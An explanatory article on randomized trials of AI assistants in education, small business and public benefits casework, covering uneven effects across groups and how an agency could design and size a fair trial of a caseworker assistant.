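Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Students with the tutor also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. If those activities counted towards the grade, some of the fall may reflect missing work rather than weaker understanding. With only 30 instructors, differences in how strictly they graded could also have affected the results.

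The estimated loss for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, was more than twice that of other students. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that effects varied between groups, so this result needs to be tested in a second trial. Hispanic students were more likely than white students to use the tutor, and students with the weakest school grades generally used it more than others. When a tool does harm, the groups that use it most may be harmed most, although many people worry that disadvantaged groups will use AI too little.

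*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an improvement in learning, the opposite result. Instructors in that trial built tools for their own classes, including a coach that discussed case studies without revealing the solution and a tutor that withheld final answers to practice problems. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, about 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11 percent were for practice or test preparation. This difference in how the tools were used might explain the different results, but the trials differed in many other ways.

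### Advice for business owners and tutors

An average effect of zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 640 small-business owners in Kenya received either an AI adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser had no detectable effect on average, but businesses that had been doing well improved by around 15 percent with it, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

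*Tutor CoPilot* (2025) describes a trial closer to decision support, because the assistant advised human tutors and the researchers measured how the tutors' students did. It involved more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors.

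Tutor CoPilot helped the students of weaker tutors most, whereas in the Kenya trial the stronger users gained most. If disadvantaged people tend to get the least experienced caseworkers, an assistant that works like Tutor CoPilot could narrow gaps between groups without using data on group membership. An agency would have to check whether its caseworkers are distributed that way.

### What an agency has to fix first

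These trials worked because someone had specified things that an agency often leaves open when it gives staff a chatbot, starting with what the assistant is for. A caseworker may use the same chatbot to shorten an email and to judge whether a claimant qualifies for help. A trial of general access would measure the average effect of whatever mix of uses staff chose, and the result could change whenever the mix did. A trial of one use, such as checking a claim for missing evidence, gives the agency a result it can apply later.

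The agency also needs a list of everyone whose case the assistant could affect, because chat logs leave out people whose cases staff handled without it. If staff open the assistant mostly for simple claims, the logs will also make it look better than it is.

To compare groups, the agency needs a lawful way to learn which claimants belong to each one. It could ask claimants on a voluntary form, keep their answers from caseworkers and the model, and have a separate statistics team link the answers to the results. Guessing race from names and addresses is a weaker method because the errors can bias the estimated gap, as they did in the tax audit study by Elzayn and colleagues.

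Trials should measure an outcome that the assistant did not help produce. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A teacher who looked only at the practice problems would have missed the worse exam results, and an agency that judged its assistant by how complete the case notes looked could make the same mistake.

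The trial also needs a comparison group without the assistant, and the agency has to decide what that group uses instead. Comparing the new system with current practice shows whether to adopt it, but may not show whether the AI part is worth paying for. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), more than 6,000 students received the same practice software with or without AI, which isolates the AI's effect. In a public agency, staff in the comparison group might open a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the official assistant's effect look smaller.

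Finally, the agency must record which version of the model produced each answer, since providers can change models without much notice. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. They took only one test afterwards, so the result is an average over both models, and nobody can tell whether one helped weaker students more than the other did.

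### Dividing the duties

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* proposes dividing this work between providers, which supply a model, and deployers, which build it into a service. It recommends that providers disclose whom they supply and study how training choices affect fairness in use, or at least give outside researchers enough information to study this. Deployers should test the system themselves and disclose information about their users. The paper argues against holding providers to a fixed standard such as the four-fifths benchmark, because they don't know how people will use the model.

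This division fits the conditions above fairly well. The agency controls the use, the list of cases, the information about groups, the outcome and the comparison. Only the provider can say for certain which model produced an answer and what has changed, so the agency should require version records and notice of changes in the contract. Under the EU AI Act, though, a deployer that substantially modifies a model may also take on a provider's duties.

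The proposal's weakness is that many deployers are small. A town that handles 2,000 claims a year can define a use and record outcomes, but it will never have enough cases to compare groups. If providers disclosed their customers, towns that use the same assistant could find each other and run one trial together. Providers may resist publishing customer lists for commercial reasons, and the proposal includes the caveat that disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will act.

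### A trial for benefits caseworkers

Suppose a housing benefit agency wants to test an assistant that reads each claim file, lists missing evidence and points to the relevant rules, while caseworkers still make the decisions. Before the trial, independent reviewers find that 20 percent of decisions are wrong. Some people wrongly get nothing, while others get too much and later have to pay it back.

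When a household first claims, the agency assigns it by lottery to the assistant group or the comparison group, and keeps that assignment for any later claim. The software shows the assistant's list only for households in the assistant group. Each caseworker handles claims from both groups, so differences between caseworkers largely cancel out. As in the larger Colorado trial, staff may apply what they learn from the tool to the comparison group. Assigning caseworkers instead of households would reduce this problem but require more claims.

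The assistant also runs on the comparison group's files, but staff don't see its output. The agency can then estimate how the assistant's suggestions would have differed from human decisions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for bail. This is possible only because the assistant is used the same way on every file. If caseworkers typed their own questions, there would be no output for claims they hadn't asked about.

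Reviewers then decide a sample of the claims again without knowing which group each claim was in. They contact some claimants directly, because the file won't contain answers to questions the caseworker never asked. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, since a reviewer can establish whether a refused claimant qualified. Counting appeals would be cheaper but less reliable, because some groups may be less likely to appeal. The agency should also count needless document requests and needless fraud investigations, which burden claimants even when the final decision is right.

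Before looking at any results, the agency publishes the few groups it will compare. It then estimates the effect of access for each group, whether or not staff opened the assistant's list. If it left out claims where staff ignored the list, the comparison would no longer be random.

### How many claims it takes

Let N be the number of claims, half of them with the assistant, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. A group that makes up a share s of the claims has only sN of them, so the standard error of its own effect is 2σ/√(sN). The variance of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is the sum of the two variances:

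4σ²/(sN) + 4σ²/((1−s)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(s(1−s))

This is 1/(s(1−s)) times the variance of the average effect. The trial therefore needs 1/(s(1−s)) times as many claims to detect a difference between the groups' effects as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size.

If the assistant cuts the rate of wrong decisions from 20 to 16 percent, a trial needs about 3,100 claims for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect. The table shows how many claims a trial needs to detect a 4-point difference between the effects on two groups.

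| Smaller group's share | Multiplier | Claims needed | Claims from the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 12,500 | 6,300 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 16,700 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 11 | 34,800 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 21 | 66,000 | 3,300 |

A trial needs about as many claims from a small group alone as it would need in total to detect the average effect. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many claims in every row. Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample in the larger Colorado trial, so the multiplier is almost 29.

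Re-reviewing 34,800 files would be expensive. If one claimant in ten is disabled, the agency could get the same precision with 13,400 reviews by running the trial for 50,000 claims, then reviewing all 5,000 from disabled people and a random 8,400 of the rest. It would have to know who is disabled before choosing the files, and it would have to weight the results to get a correct overall average.

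The multiplier can be smaller when a lottery assigns whole classes or offices. An unusually good teacher raises the scores of both boys and girls in a class, so much of that variation cancels out when the two groups are compared. In Tennessee, the standard error was 0.019 for the average effect and 0.022 for the difference between Black students and others, where the rule would have predicted about 0.038. The multiplier is smaller partly because assigning whole classes makes the average effect harder to estimate, which does not make the estimate of the difference more precise.

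### Reading the result

Suppose the trial finds that wrong decisions fell by 4.3 percentage points for most claimants but by only 1.3 points for disabled claimants. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Disabled claimants probably gained less than others, but the interval for their own effect runs from a fall in wrong decisions of about 4 points to a rise of about 1.4.

Fan and Wang propose a rule for deciding whether an agency with such a result should fix the problem, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The rule considers the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the interval, the number of relevant cases in the smaller group and the harm from being wrong. In their simulations, it reduced losses from bad decisions by 19 percent compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. Here, an agency with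 no prior view would put the chance that the true difference exceeds 1 point at about 92 percent. Since someone can lose their home because of a wrong refusal, that seems enough to justify looking for the cause.

The agency should start with the records of use. They might show that caseworkers opened the list for only 25 percent of disabled people's claims, compared with 70 percent of other people's. If the assistant has no effect when nobody opens the list, then opening it reduced the error rate by about 5 points for disabled claimants and 6 points for the others. The model would then be working about equally well for both groups, and the agency should find out why staff don't open the list for disabled claimants before it pays for a different model.
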